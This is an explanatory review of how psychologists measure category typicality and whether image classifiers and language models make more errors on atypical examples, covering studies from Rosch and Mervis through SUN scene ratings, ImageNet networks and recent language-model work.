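# Typicality and Classifier Error: Whether Machines Misclassify the Poor Examples of a Category

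## What typicality is and why it might predict error

Typicality, or representativeness, is how good an example an item is of its category. Most English speakers find a robin a better example of a bird than a penguin, and a chair a better example of furniture than a radio, even though they know penguins are birds. Psychologists have studied these differences since the early 1970s, largely because they predict behaviour. People learn the typical members of a category sooner, recognise them faster and make fewer mistakes about them.

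Computer programs that sort images or text into categories make mistakes too, possibly on the same items. Suppose a program does well on robins and badly on penguins. Perhaps it never learned what a bird is and relies on typical features, meaning properties that most members of a category have but membership does not require, such as flight. A simpler explanation might be that its training data included few penguins, or that penguins look like another category on its list of answers. These explanations are hard to tell apart, partly because researchers measure typicality in several ways that do not always agree.

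### Good and poor examples

*Family Resemblances* (Rosch and Mervis, 1975) proposed that the typical members of a category are the ones that share the most traits with the other members. It drew on the philosopher Ludwig Wittgenstein's idea that members of a category may resemble one another as relatives do, each sharing some traits with some of the others, with few or no traits common to all. On the traditional view, by contrast, a category has a definition, and whatever meets the definition is a full and equal member.

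To test this, they took 20 items from each of six everyday categories: furniture, vehicles, fruit, weapons, vegetables and clothing. Four hundred students had a minute and a half per item to write down its attributes. Each attribute's weight was the number of items in the category that had it, so an attribute true of 15 vehicles counted 15. An item's family resemblance score was the sum of its attributes' weights. Rosch had already collected ratings, on a seven-point scale, of how well each item fitted people's idea or image of the category. The rank correlation between score and rating ranged from 0.84 for vegetables to 0.94 for weapons.

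Hardly any attribute was shared by all 20 members of a category. Four of the categories had one such attribute and two had none, and some of the shared attributes were no use as a definition, such as "you eat it" for fruit. But the five most typical vehicles had 36 attributes in common, while the five least typical had two. Rosch and Mervis thought people might feel sure that a definition exists because they think of the best examples, which do have a lot in common.

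Typical members also share fewer attributes with neighbouring categories. For pictures of cars, rated typicality correlated at −0.86 with the number of attributes a car shared with trucks, buses or motorcycles. For chairs, compared with sofas, stools and cushions, the correlation was −0.67.

In natural categories, the items most like their own category also tend to be the least like other categories, so Rosch and Mervis separated the two properties by using artificial categories made of letter strings. Students learned by trial and error to sort the strings into two groups. In one version, the groups had no letters in common, and only the resemblance within a group varied. Students made an average of 2.4 errors during learning on the strings most like their own group and 9.5 on those least like it. Even after they had mastered the task, they took 532 milliseconds to sort the most typical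 strings and 765 to sort the least typical. In another version, every string resembled its own group equally, and only the number of letters it shared with the rival group varied. Errors rose from 7.1 for the strings with the least overlap to 12.6 for those with the most. An item can therefore be a poor example because it is unlike its own category or because it is like another one, and people make more errors in both cases.

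There are two main accounts of how people categorize things. Prototype theory holds that people store a prototype, a kind of summary or average of the category, and judge new items by their similarity to it. Exemplar theory holds that people remember individual members and compare new items with those. In *Concepts as Prototypes*, the psychologist Hampton observes that the two theories make much the same predictions about doubtful cases, since both rest on similarity. The choice between them makes little difference to the machine experiments.

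### Poor examples and doubtful ones

A penguin is a poor example of a bird, but it is certainly a bird. Bookends are a poor example of furniture and also a borderline item, meaning that it is unclear whether they are furniture at all.

McCloskey and Glucksberg (1978), in *Natural categories*, gave thirty students 540 pairs of an item and a category and asked them in two separate sessions whether the item belonged to the category. The students consistently agreed that chairs are furniture and cucumbers are not. They disagreed about intermediate items such as bookends, and often changed their own answers between sessions. According to Hampton, up to 25% of answers about such items changed.

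Penguins are less typical birds than robins, but they are just as fully members of the category. *Typicality, Graded Membership, and Vagueness* (Hampton, 2007) explains this with a threshold model in which similarity to the prototype determines both typicality and membership judgments, but through different curves. Rated typicality keeps rising with similarity. Willingness to call something a member follows an S-shaped curve that is close to zero for dissimilar items, rises steeply over a middle range, and then levels off at one. Robins and penguins are both on the flat top, at different distances past the threshold, while bookends are on the slope.

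The model fits McCloskey and Glucksberg's data fairly well. Hampton (1998), in *Similarity-based categorization and fuzziness of natural categories*, reanalysed 482 of their items and found that mean rated typicality correlated at 0.89 with the share of students who accepted the item as a category member. Some items broke the pattern. Students accepted whales as fish less often than their typicality predicted, and tomatoes as fruit more often. Hampton suggested that people give more weight to appearance when they rate typicality and more weight to an item's underlying nature when they decide on membership.

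Borderline items make it hard to count a machine's errors. A program that calls a penguin a fish is wrong, but people disagree about whether bookends are furniture, so a program that says they aren't is marked wrong only if the person who wrote the answer key thought they were. Such items can be common. In Hampton's reanalysis, 324 of the 482 items had acceptance rates between 5% and 95%. A study that includes them may find more "errors" at low typicality even if the program got nothing plainly wrong.

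### Classifiers and ImageNet

A classifier is a program that takes an input, such as a photograph, and returns a label from a fixed list. Most of the classifiers discussed here are neural networks, which learn from examples labelled by people. Training adjusts the network's internal numbers, often many millions of them, until its answers mostly match those labels. For each input, the network computes a probability for every label on the list and returns the label with the highest probability. That probability is called the network's confidence, and it can be 99% even when the label is wrong.

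Before assigning a label, the network converts the input into a list of numbers, commonly hundreds or thousands of them, called an embedding. These numbers are the coordinates of a point, and the space of all such points is the feature space. Inputs that the network processes alike end up close together. Rosch and Mervis built a similar space from human judgments. Fifteen raters per category judged how alike every pair of items was, and a scaling procedure turned the judgments into positions in three dimensions. Items with higher family resemblance lay closer to the centre, with correlations of 0.89 to 0.95. A network's feature space is instead shaped by whatever helped to reproduce the training labels, so its distances are not guaranteed to match human ones.

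The decision boundary is the surface in feature space where the classifier switches from one label to another. On the boundary, two labels are equally probable. A misclassified item lies on the wrong side. The classifier's boundary need not run through the items that people find borderline, and an item that people are sure belongs to a category can lie right next to it.

ImageNet is a collection of labelled photographs used in many image-recognition experiments. The computer scientist Fei-Fei Li and colleagues introduced it in 2009. They gathered candidate pictures from web searches and paid online workers to check what each one showed. ImageNet contains more than 14 million images, but most studies use a subset with 1,000 classes, about 1.28 million training images and 50,000 further images for measuring accuracy. Each picture has one label, which is sometimes wrong. The classes are narrow,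 with separate ones for robins, ostriches, king penguins and over a hundred breeds of dog, but none for birds in general. Because typicality is relative to a category, a photograph of a king penguin can be an excellent example of its ImageNet class even though the animal is a poor example of a bird.

### Three measures of typicality

Rated typicality is how typical of a category people judge an item to be, measured by ratings or by votes for the best and worst examples. Many of the classic figures come from Rosch, who had 209 English speakers rate 565 items in ten categories from 1 (most typical) to 7 (least typical), according to *Do language models learn typicality judgments from text?* (2021).

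Training typicality is how well the training data represent an item. Researchers usually estimate it in a model's feature space, from the density of training examples around the item or from the item's distance to its class average. *A mathematical theory of semantic development in deep neural networks* (2018) defines typicality more formally, as an item's position along the axis that the trained network uses to distinguish one group of items from another. That position follows from the statistics of the training data, and the paper proves that the network it studies performs better on more typical items. This proof is the clearest reason to expect a link between typicality and error, though it covers only that network and that definition.

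Model-scored typicality comes from a classifier's own output, such as the probability it gives the correct class. It takes little computation but is easy to misuse. A classifier errs exactly when it gives another class a higher probability than the correct one, so it is almost true by definition that its errors cluster where the correct class scored low. The measure becomes informative when the scores come from one model and the errors from another.

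These measures can disagree, and typicality ratings also vary between groups of raters. *Exploring Category Structure with Contextual Language Models and Lexical Semantic Networks* (2023) compared Rosch's American ratings with British ones from 2005 on the items and categories they shared. Rosch's ratings had an average correlation of 0.66 with those of the younger British raters and 0.57 with those of the older ones, while the two British groups correlated with each other at 0.86. The American and British studies differed in decade, country, sample size and procedure, so it is hard to say which of these mattered. This variation affects any correlation between typicality ratings and a machine's errors.

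Rated typicality can differ from training typicality because people's ratings don't depend only on how often they encounter a thing. The textbook chapter *Nature of Categories* gives the example of rugs and tables. Its author sees both every day, but the table is much more typical as furniture. A classifier trained on pictures of ordinary living rooms would have plenty of rugs to learn from. Hampton notes that people also consider how well an item serves its purpose. A density estimate in feature space has no obvious equivalent.

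Language models give direct evidence of a mismatch. *From Tokens to Thoughts* (Shani, Soffer and colleagues, 2025) examined how more than 40 models embed 1,049 items in 34 categories from the classic psychology studies. Grouping the items by embedding recovered the human categories well above chance. Within the categories, though, the correlation between the embedding-based scores and rated typicality was below 0.2 for most models. The method needs access to a model's internals, so closed models such as GPT-5 and Claude could not be tested.

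*Using Artificial Populations to Study Psychological Phenomena in Neural Models* (2023) found that masked language models, which fill in a missing word, were more certain about typical items than atypical ones, as people are. Causal models, which predict the next word, showed the opposite pattern. These are older models, and the result may not apply to current ones, but it is a reason not to treat a model's certainty as a substitute for human judgment.

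### A worked example

Suppose a classifier sees a single number for each item and must assign the item to one of two equally common classes, A and B. The number is normally distributed in each class with standard deviation 1, and its mean is 0 in A and 4 in B. The most accurate rule is to choose the class in which the observed number is more likely. The two distributions have the same shape, so their curves cross halfway between the means, at 2. The classifier therefore answers A below 2 and B above 2.

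The classifier mislabels an item of class A if its number exceeds 2. About 2.3% of a normal distribution lies more than two standard deviations above the mean, so the classifier mislabels about 2.3% of class A. It makes no errors on the 95.4% of the class that lies within two standard deviations of the mean.

Another 2.3% of class A lies in the other tail, below −2. These items are as far from the centre and as rare in the training data as the misclassified ones, but the classifier labels them all correctly. The errors are therefore only half of the atypical items, the half that departs from class A towards B. Rosch and Mervis's students, by contrast, made more errors on strings unlike the others in their group, even when those strings shared no letters with the rival group.

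The same example shows how two measures can conflict. By Bayes' rule, the probability that an item with value x belongs to class A is 1/(1 + e^(4x − 8)). Here are four members of class A:

| Value | Distance from the centre of A, in standard deviations | Probability of A | Label given |
|---|---|---|---|
| −3 | 3 | 0.999999998 | A |
| 0 | 0 | 0.9997 | A |
| 1.5 | 1.5 | 0.88 | A |
| 3 | 3 | 0.02 | B |

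The items at −3 and 3 tie for the worst example by distance, which is a form of training typicality. But the item at −3 is the best of the four by the classifier's probability, ahead of the one at the centre. The classifier mislabels the item at 3 with 98% confidence because it is a rather good example of class B.

This result depends on how far apart the classes are. If class B moves to N(2,1), the boundary shifts to 1, the error rate rises to 15.9%, and most of the failures lie between one and two standard deviations from the mean, where items are only mildly unusual. Real feature spaces also have many dimensions. With two round clusters, an item can be unusual in any direction perpendicular to the line between their centres without affecting how it is classified. With a thousand classes, other classes lie in many directions, so an unusual item is more likely to be misclassified, but we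 can't tell how much more likely from the arithmetic alone.

So far, people and the classifier have used the same feature. Suppose instead that people judge typicality by an object's shape and ignore the background of the photograph, while the classifier relies on the background. Both features have the same distributions as before and vary independently within each class. The classifier still mislabels 2.3% of class A, but the errors are now the pictures with a background value above 2. Their shapes are a random draw from the class, so about 95% of the mislabeled objects have a shape within the ordinary range, and oddly shaped objects are mislabeled no more often than the rest. Rated typicality therefore doesn't predict error here, even though every error is atypical in the feature the classifier uses.

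A spurious link between typicality and error can also appear. If photographers tend to put oddly shaped chairs in odd rooms, then shape and background are correlated, and rated typicality will predict the errors even of a classifier that ignores shape.

### Three claims about typicality and error

The idea that machines stumble over the poor examples contains three claims, and evidence for one does not automatically support the next.

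1. Classifiers misclassify atypical items more often than typical ones.
2. Atypicality causes those errors.
3. The errors reveal that the classifier relies on typical features instead of the concept.

Comparing error rates is enough to test the first claim, as long as the measure of typicality is specified. The claim can be true by one measure and false by another for the same errors, as the shape-and-background case shows.

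Showing that low typicality causes errors requires more than a correlation between the two. Poor examples may also be rarer, blurrier, smaller in the frame or more often mislabelled, and any of these could cause the errors on its own. The most convincing evidence would come from varying an item's typicality while holding these other factors fixed, much as Rosch and Mervis did with their letter strings.

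People usually mean the third claim when they say that a machine "doesn't really know what a bird is", and it is the hardest to establish. The classifier in the worked example already applies the best possible rule to its one input number. Its errors come from the overlap between the classes, so a better understanding of the concept would not remove them without more information. An error supports the third claim only if the item is a member without the typical feature or a nonmember with it, the input contains enough information to determine membership, and the classifier follows the typical feature anyway.

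There also has to be a fact about membership for the classifier to get wrong. That is doubtful for furniture or vehicles, because Rosch and Mervis found so few attributes shared by all the members. A classifier that weighs many typical features of furniture may be doing all that can be done to decide what counts as furniture. Birds are a better test, because biology settles that penguins are birds. Odd numbers are better still, because their definition settles every case, even though people rate some odd numbers as better examples than others.

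## Scenes and objects rated by people

Testing whether a classifier does worse on poor examples requires people's ratings of how typical each picture is and a record of the classifier's errors. *Estimating scene typicality from human ratings and image features* (Ehinger, Xiao and colleagues, 2011) provides both for photographs of places such as beaches, bedrooms and factories. Its classifier is long obsolete, but the comparison is direct and covers thousands of pictures.

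### Voting for the best and worst scenes

The photographs came from the SUN (Scene UNderstanding) database, which the same group had built. They searched an electronic dictionary for nouns that could complete the sentence "I am in a place", which gave them about 900 categories. They then downloaded pictures of each from the web. Nine people, some of them authors, removed the pictures that did not fit the written definition of their category (Xiao, Ehinger and colleagues, 2016, *SUN Database*). The group also discarded blurred, distorted and black-and-white pictures. This cleaning removed some possible causes of error other than typicality.

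The typicality experiment used the 706 categories with at least 22 pictures each, 124,901 pictures in all. The 935 participants lived in the United States and worked through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks. The researchers told them they were choosing illustrations for a dictionary. On each trial, a participant read the name and definition of a category and, as a check, picked the one matching picture out of four. The participant then saw 20 random pictures from the category and clicked on the three best examples. The same pictures then reappeared in a new arrangement, and the participant clicked on the three worst. Each picture appeared 12 to 15 times over the experiment.

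Most participants seem to have paid attention. They passed the check 97% of the time, and they chose the same picture as both best and worst on only 2% of trials, compared with 40% for random clicking. The researchers dropped 19 people who did this on at least a quarter of their trials.

Each picture's score came from its votes:

typicality = (best votes − 0.9 × worst votes) / number of appearances

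A photograph of a beach that appeared 14 times and received six best votes and two worst votes would score (6 − 0.9 × 2) / 14 = 0.30. Scores can range from −0.9 to 1. The factor of 0.9 is arbitrary and serves mainly to break ties. With a factor of 1, a picture with three votes of each kind would score 0, the same as a picture that nobody chose, but with 0.9 it scores 0.02. Ehinger and colleagues found that any factor from 0.5 to 0.999 produced nearly the same ranking.

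These scores measure rated typicality, but only relative to the other pictures in the database. Participants had to choose the three best and three worst of 20 pictures, however good they all were, so a low-scoring bedroom may be an ordinary bedroom in a category full of better ones. The researchers simulated random voting to see how much of the ranking could be luck. In 401 categories, the top picture scored at least three standard deviations above the average top picture in the simulation. In 46 others, including closets, desert roads and factories, it scored about as well as chance would predict, possibly because the pictures were too similar for any to stand out.

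The scores are also coarse. A picture that appeared 14 times would get about two best votes and two worst votes on average, and one more best vote would raise its score by 0.07. Such noise usually makes a relationship look weaker than it is.

### Accuracy on typical and atypical scenes

For the classification test, Ehinger and colleagues used the 397 categories that had at least 100 pictures. They drew 50 pictures at random from each category to train the classifier and another 50 to test it. The classifier was a support vector machine, not a neural network. This standard method learns a boundary between two groups, and here it separated each category from all the rest. It used hand-designed measurements of the whole image, such as its colours, textures, edge directions and rough layout, and did not identify any objects. It labelled 38% of the test pictures correctly, compared with 0.25%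 expected from guessing.

The researchers then divided the test pictures into quarters by rated typicality. The classifier was right on about 50% of the most typical quarter and 23% of the least typical, and the differences between quarters were statistically significant.

Every trial produced three best votes and three worst votes, so all the categories have nearly the same average score, and a category that supplies many highly rated pictures must also supply low-rated ones. The top quarter is therefore unlikely to have contained more pictures from easy categories.

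Still, the classifier misclassified half of the most typical pictures. Of its roughly 12,300 errors, about 31% were on the least typical quarter of the pictures and about 20% on the most typical quarter, where an even spread would have put about 25% on each. Nearly 70% of the errors were therefore on pictures outside the least typical quarter.

Many of the failures on good examples probably came from overlap between neighbouring categories. Xiao and colleagues later added features from a neural network, which raised overall accuracy to 42.7%, but the improved classifier still recognised only about one bedroom in ten, while the people they tested recognised every one. The pictures it most confidently mistook for bedrooms included a hospital room, a dorm room and a hotel room. A photograph can be an excellent example of a bedroom and still differ from a hotel room only in details that a summary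 of texture and layout leaves out. The votes for best and worst example measured how well a picture fitted its own category, not how close it came to another.

Some of the categories are also hard for people. Xiao and colleagues asked workers to sort pictures into the same 397 categories, and the 13 most reliable workers were right 68.5% of the time. They took two thirds of the bayous for rivers and 83% of the apses for cathedral interiors. A classifier that makes the same mistakes is wrong according to the answer key, but its errors are hardly peculiar to machines. Ehinger and colleagues noted that scenes have vaguer boundaries than objects do, and that a natural scene often lies between two categories, such as forest and mountain or river and lake. If people's mistakes also fall mainly on the low-scoring pictures, doubt about which category those pictures belong to might explain part of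 the classifier's poor performance on them.

The classifier's confidence also rose with typicality. Confidence in this study was a score for how well a picture fitted a category, not a probability, with values near 1 for a clear fit and near −1 for a clear mismatch. With 397 categories, even the correctly labelled pictures averaged below zero. Confidence rose more steeply with typicality for pictures the classifier got right than for those it got wrong, so it was a poorer guide to typicality when the classifier was wrong.

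Ehinger and colleagues concluded that typical scenes contain more of the visual features that distinguish their category, but said they could not claim that people use the same features. A more mundane explanation is that 50 training pictures of beaches will include many that resemble a typical beach and perhaps none that resemble an odd one. The votes measure rated typicality, and the experiment cannot separate its effect from the effect of training typicality.

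### Network scores and ratings of objects

Neural networks became the main method of image classification after 2012. Lake, Zaremba and colleagues (2015), in *Deep Neural Networks Predict Category Typicality Ratings for Images*, used the score a network gives a picture for its correct category as a measure of typicality, and asked whether it matches people's typicality ratings. They did not count classification errors.

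The researchers chose eight ImageNet categories: bananas, bathtubs, coffee mugs, envelopes, pillows, soap dispensers, table lamps and teapots. For each category they found 16 pictures that were not in the ImageNet training set. The pictures varied as widely as possible but always showed a single large object, unobstructed and from a standard angle, which rules out some other reasons a poor example might be hard to recognise. Thirty people rated every picture from 1 (very good) to 7 (very poor), using Rosch and Mervis's instructions. When the raters were split into random halves, the two halves' average ratings had a rank correlation of 0.92, which is roughly the highest correlation with human ratings that any model could be expected to reach.

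The networks were AlexNet, OverFeat and GoogLeNet, leading classifiers from 2012 to 2014. Their developers had trained them to choose among ImageNet's 1,000 labels and had given them no information about typicality. In its final step, such a network has reduced the picture to a list of features x and computes a raw score for each category j:

y_j = Σ_i w_ij x_i

The weights w_ij work rather like a prototype of the category, since the score is high when the picture's features match them. The network then converts the raw scores into probabilities:

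z_j = e^(y_j) / Σ_k e^(y_k)

A high score for any other category lowers the probability of category j. Rosch and Mervis similarly found that likeness to a rival category makes an item a poorer example of its own. Lake and colleagues tried both the probability and the raw score as measures of typicality, and the choice made little difference. The average rank correlations with people's ratings were 0.67 using probabilities and 0.65 using raw scores for OverFeat, 0.67 and 0.67 for AlexNet, and 0.63 and 0.69 for GoogLeNet. This is a weak test of whether rival categories matter, because training a network to tell categories apart may already build some of the rivals' influence into the raw scores.

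A simpler classifier, also trained on ImageNet pictures but using hand-designed features of small image patches, reached only 0.28. The researchers also built a prototype at each layer of OverFeat and AlexNet by averaging the network's responses to about 1,300 training pictures per category. Distance from the prototype matched the ratings better in layers closer to the network's output. People's judgments evidently depend on properties that simple image statistics do not capture, and a network learns some of these properties while learning to classify.

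The results varied a lot between categories:

| Category | OverFeat | AlexNet | GoogLeNet | Simpler classifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Banana | 0.82 | 0.80 | 0.73 | 0.40 |
| Bathtub | 0.68 | 0.74 | 0.48 | 0.39 |
| Coffee mug | 0.62 | 0.84 | 0.84 | 0.63 |
| Envelope | 0.79 | 0.62 | 0.75 | 0.38 |
| Pillow | 0.67 | 0.55 | 0.69 | 0.11 |
| Soap dispenser | 0.74 | 0.79 | 0.82 | 0.09 |
| Table lamp | 0.69 | 0.80 | 0.70 | 0.48 |
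| Teapot | 0.38 | 0.21 | 0.07 | −0.23 |

With only 16 pictures, a rank correlation must reach about 0.5 to differ significantly from zero at the 5% level. None of the networks has a correlation near 0.5 for teapots.

Even where people's ratings and the network's scores correlated highly, they differed on some images in informative ways. People seemed to compare bananas with an ideal one, yellow and without spots. OverFeat scored a spotted banana and a greenish plantain about as highly as the perfect bananas. Most real bananas are not perfect, so training on photographs is unlikely to teach a network that ideal. People also found rectangular bed pillows more typical than decorative couch pillows, while OverFeat scored the couch pillows higher. Lake and colleagues noticed that ImageNet's training pictures contained surprisingly few bed pillows, so the network's scores may have reflected its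 training data fairly accurately.

These disagreements do not necessarily involve a wrong label. A network that gives a plantain a high score for "banana" will probably call it a banana, and whether that is a mistake depends on whether plantains count as bananas. OverFeat did mislabel a red bathtub as a dining table and a blue coffee mug as a bucket. Lake and colleagues list both among the outliers in their comparison because people rated these pictures as more typical than the network's scores would suggest. Two pictures are weak evidence, but they are not clear cases of a network misclassifying what people regard as the worst examples.

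Lake and colleagues acknowledged that it was still unclear how typicality relates to classifier performance. The simpler classifier's ratings correlated only weakly with people's, which suggests that a large set of training pictures is not enough to match them. But GoogLeNet was much more accurate than the other two networks and matched people's ratings no better. In ImageNet competitions, where a classifier may make five guesses per picture, a group of GoogLeNet networks missed the correct label 6.7% of the time, against 14.2% for OverFeat and 16.4% for AlexNet. The researchers could not compare the networks with equally accurate systems of a different design, because none existed yet.

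### Newer image models

Inbar and Golan (2025), in *From Pixels to Human Typicality Judgments*, tested newer networks on far more categories. They used existing data in which 30 to 33 people chose the most and least typical of five pictures from a category. They kept the 785 categories in which all five pictures clearly belonged to the category, so borderline items could not affect the results. Including the other categories did not change the overall results.

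They took features from five vision transformers, a newer type of image network than those Lake and colleagues studied, and combined each with three rules for scoring how well a picture fits a category. The prototype and exemplar rules follow the psychological theories of the same names. The decision-bound rule uses a weighted sum of features, as an ordinary classifier does, so it can score an extreme example higher than a central one, as with the item at −3 in the worked example.

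A model had to predict both the best and the worst picture that a person chose. There are 20 possible pairs, so chance is 5%. The prototype rule had the highest accuracy, 15.3%, using features from a network trained to classify ImageNet pictures. Predicting one person's choices from everyone else's gave 32.75%, so the best model got a little over a third of the way from chance to that ceiling. No model was significantly better than all the others. Inbar and Golan also measured how well each rule classified pictures. With the same features, the decision-bound rule was clearly the most accurate classifier, but it had no such advantage in predicting typicality judgments.

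Vemuri, Shah and Varma (2024), in *How Well Do Deep Learning Models Capture Human Concepts?*, studied kinds of things instead of individual pictures. They tested, for example, whether models place robins nearer the centre of the bird category than penguins. They used 27 categories, and their human data came from lists instead of ratings. The 250 participants had 30 seconds to list members of a category, and an item's typicality was the share of people who listed it. These shares usually correlate with typicality ratings, but they depend partly on how easily a word comes to mind.

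For the image networks, Vemuri and colleagues gathered at least 20 photographs of each item and removed the background in most categories. They averaged the network's features over an item's photographs and compared the result with the average for the whole category. The number of photographs mattered in a trial run with birds, where the average of many photographs gave a correlation of 0.24, but a single random photograph per bird gave anything from −0.25 to 0.47.

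Across all 27 categories, no image network had an average rank correlation above 0.15, and AlexNet, the oldest of them, scored almost as high as the best. Language models, which received only the names of the items, reached 0.43. CLIP, which was trained on images and text together, reached 0.41 from the names and 0.27 from the photographs. The best combination, AlexNet with a small language model, reached 0.50. Some of that gain is automatic, because adding a second predictor to a formula never worsens its fit to the data used to make it.

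These correlations are much lower than the 0.63 to 0.67 that Lake and colleagues found, but the tasks were very different. Lake and colleagues tested categories the networks had learned to recognise, such as bananas and teapots. Vemuri and colleagues tested broad categories such as birds, for which ImageNet has no label, so nothing in the training required the networks to arrange all birds around a typical one. People's lists also reflect what they learned from conversation and schooling, little of which is visible in photographs with the background removed. The low correlations are therefore weak evidence about whether an image network would mislabel a penguin.

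### Language models and typicality

Language models match people's typicality ratings best when researchers ask the models for ratings directly. Pedrotti, Rambelli and colleagues (2025), in *How Humans and LLMs Organize Conceptual Knowledge*, cite work from 2024 that found correlations of 0.60 to 0.64 between ChatGPT's ratings and people's. Indirect methods give lower correlations. The same review cites 0.24 to 0.41 from *Do language models learn typicality judgments from text?*, which used the probabilities that models from 2021 and earlier assigned to sentences such as "football is a sport".

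Pedrotti and colleagues also ran their own experiment, which tested eight open models on both categorizing items and recognizing typical ones. The researchers had 365 Italian speakers list types of 187 everyday things, such as dogs and drinking glasses. They then calculated how readily each type came to mind and used this as their measure of typicality. For the categorization task, the models received up to ten types from one list and had to identify the category. Each model picked the right one of the 187 categories for between 84% and 98% of the lists.

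The models did much worse at recognising typical items. For each category, the researchers took the types that came to mind most and least readily and checked which one the model rated as more plausible. For glasses, they compared "a glass tumbler is a type of glass" with the same sentence about a shot glass. The best model, Llama 3.1 with 70 billion parameters, was right 61% to 73% of the time, depending on how many types people had listed for the category. Guessing would be right half the time, and several other models hardly beat that. The categorization task was easier than it sounds, because the name of a type often contains the name of its category. Even so, a model can be very good at assigning items to categories while its ratings barely reflect the order in which people think of those items.

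Shani and colleagues found a similar split inside individual models. They measured an item's typicality by how similar its embedding was to that of the category's name. A language model processes words in successive layers, each with its own embeddings. The layers whose embeddings best separated the categories agreed less with people's typicality ratings than the input layer did. Probability and certainty can also conflict within one model. In *Using Artificial Populations to Study Psychological Phenomena in Neural Models*, the models gave typical items higher probabilities in nearly every category, even the models whose certainty was lower for typical items than for atypical ones.

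The newest evidence is about which examples models name, not how they rate them. In *The One-Word Census*, Parikh (2026) gave 105 language models, including GPT-6.1 and Claude Sonnet 5.5, instructions such as "Name a tree. Reply with one word only." Each model answered eight times, and 95% of the answers to this instruction were "oak". In older data, 31% of American undergraduates gave oak as their first answer. Across 20 categories, the most common answer made up an average of 69% of responses for models and 36% for people. The comparison is rough because the students were listing as many examples as they could, and only their first answers counted.

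Parikh also counted only each model's most frequent answer for the 14 categories with full human data. The models and the students had the same top answer in only five of them. Oranges were the first fruit named by 14% of the students but made up just three of the models' 828 answers. This doesn't mean that the models can't recognise an orange as a fruit. The example a model tends to name reveals little about how it would rank the others, and even less about which it would misclassify.

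### Why ratings and errors can come apart

Of these studies, only the SUN study compared error rates for typical and atypical items. The others mostly measured how closely a model's ordering of items matched people's. A close match does not show that the model fails on the items people find atypical, because it can rank those items low and still classify them correctly. A model can also fail on those items when its overall ordering matches people's poorly.

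A network's scores for "bathtub" could match people's ratings perfectly across a set of bathtub pictures, and its errors would still depend on how each picture scored for the other labels. For example, the network might give a raw "bathtub" score of 12 to one photograph and 9 to another that people consider a worse example. If the first also scores 13 for "dining table", while the second scores no more than 5 for any other label, the network will mislabel the better example and label the worse one correctly.

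Using probabilities instead of raw scores takes the other labels into account, but it doesn't remove the problem. A picture with a 45% probability for the correct label is misclassified if another label has 50%, while a picture with 30% is classified correctly if no other label has more than 20%. A very accurate classifier could also label 16 teapots correctly while its probabilities for them fell from 99% to 60% in exactly the order of people's ratings, which would give a perfect rank correlation.

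A classifier's scores can also correlate weakly with people's ratings even when all its errors fall on poor examples. Suppose a classifier mislabels only five of 100 pictures, the five that people rated worst, and gives them its five lowest scores. If it ranks the other 95 in an order unrelated to the ratings, the rank correlation over all 100 will average only about 0.14, because it depends mostly on the 95 pictures that the classifier got right.

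## Objects with a strange form, pose or setting

Correlations over a whole set of pictures reveal little about the oddest ones, so some researchers have collected odd pictures and counted classifiers' errors on them. The object may have a strange form, be seen from an unusual angle, or appear in an unexpected place or among unexpected things. People can usually still name it.

Saleh, Elgammal and colleagues (2015), in *Toward a Taxonomy and Computational Models of Abnormalities in Images*, asked people what makes a picture look abnormal. They gathered 1,001 pictures from earlier collections and from web searches for phrases such as "weird living room". Four people explained in their own words what was odd, which produced a list of 21 reasons. Sixty online workers then ticked the reasons that applied, six workers to a picture. Their answers formed three clusters: oddities in the object itself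 (such as a missing part or a strange shape, colour or material), oddities in its context (an unusual size, location or pose, or an odd combination of object and scene), and strange scenes and events. By majority vote, about 63% of the pictures were odd mainly because of the object.

### Abnormal objects

Saleh, Elgammal and Feldman (2016), in *The Role of Typicality in Object Classification*, tested five image networks from 2012 to 2014 on pictures of abnormal aeroplanes, boats, cars, chairs, motorbikes and sofas. The networks had learned from ImageNet's ordinary photographs. The table gives their top-1 error, the percentage of pictures for which the network's first answer was wrong.

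| Network | Standard ImageNet test pictures | New typical pictures | Atypical pictures |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 38.1 | 49.5 | 75.0 |
| OverFeat | 35.1 | 45.4 | 75.6 |
| Caffe | 39.4 | 51.9 | 77.1 |
| VGG-16 | 30.9 | 44.0 | 77.8 |
| VGG-19 | 30.5 | 43.7 | 76.4 |

Networks tend to do worse on any new collection of pictures, even of ordinary things. Collections differ in how people found, cropped and selected the photographs. To measure this effect, Saleh and colleagues added the pictures in the middle column, 8,570 typical-looking examples of the same six kinds of object, taken from a different ImageNet competition and absent from the training data. AlexNet's error rose by about 11 points on these and by 37 points on the abnormal objects. If changing the collection adds the same amount of error in both cases, the other 25 or so points come from the abnormal pictures themselves. The VGG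 networks were clearly better than AlexNet on ordinary pictures but no better on abnormal ones.

The control is imperfect because pictures from another ImageNet competition may resemble the training data more than pictures found by searching for strange objects do, whatever the objects look like. Saleh and colleagues also do not report typicality ratings for the new ordinary pictures or how often people named the abnormal objects correctly. Some of those objects may have been borderline items, since the reasons in the 2015 taxonomy include "mixture of object classes" and "unknown object".

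In the taxonomy paper, Saleh and colleagues report exactly the same error rates, 75 to 78%, for their set of 1,001 pictures, which includes ordinary objects in odd settings. Five networks would not produce identical figures on two different sets, so it is unclear which set these rates come from.

The 2016 paper also tried to reduce the errors by changing how much each training picture counts. A network learns by reducing its loss, a number that measures how wrong its answers are. Normally every training picture contributes equally. Saleh and colleagues multiplied the loss ℓ of each picture x by a weight τ:

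L = Σ_n τ(x_n) ℓ(x_n)

Most of the weights depended on each training picture's typicality, which a separate program estimated from how densely the other training pictures lay around it in a space of simple visual features. Prototype theory suggests giving more weight to typical pictures, since people learn a category well from good examples. One could also argue for giving more weight to atypical pictures, because they show how much a category can vary. A third scheme favoured both extremes, with the weight τ = α(T − μ)^d + β, where T is a picture's typicality, μ is the average typicality and d is an even number.

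The researchers retrained AlexNet on 16,153 ImageNet pictures of the six kinds of object. These are its accuracies after ten passes through the data:

| Pictures given more weight | Accuracy on atypical pictures (%) | Accuracy on typical pictures (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 65.2 | 83.5 |
| Random ones | 66.5 | 83.8 |
| Typical ones | 68.6 | 79.9 |
| Atypical ones | 70.7 | 84.1 |
| Both extremes (d = 4) | 71.5 | 83.5 |
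| Those the network scored as typical | 69.5 | 85.8 |
| Memorable ones | 68.3 | 84.0 |

Even without weights, the retrained network classified 65% of the atypical pictures correctly, compared with 25% for the original AlexNet, presumably in part because it had six categories to choose from instead of 1,000. The original error rates therefore exaggerate AlexNet's difficulty recognizing atypical objects.

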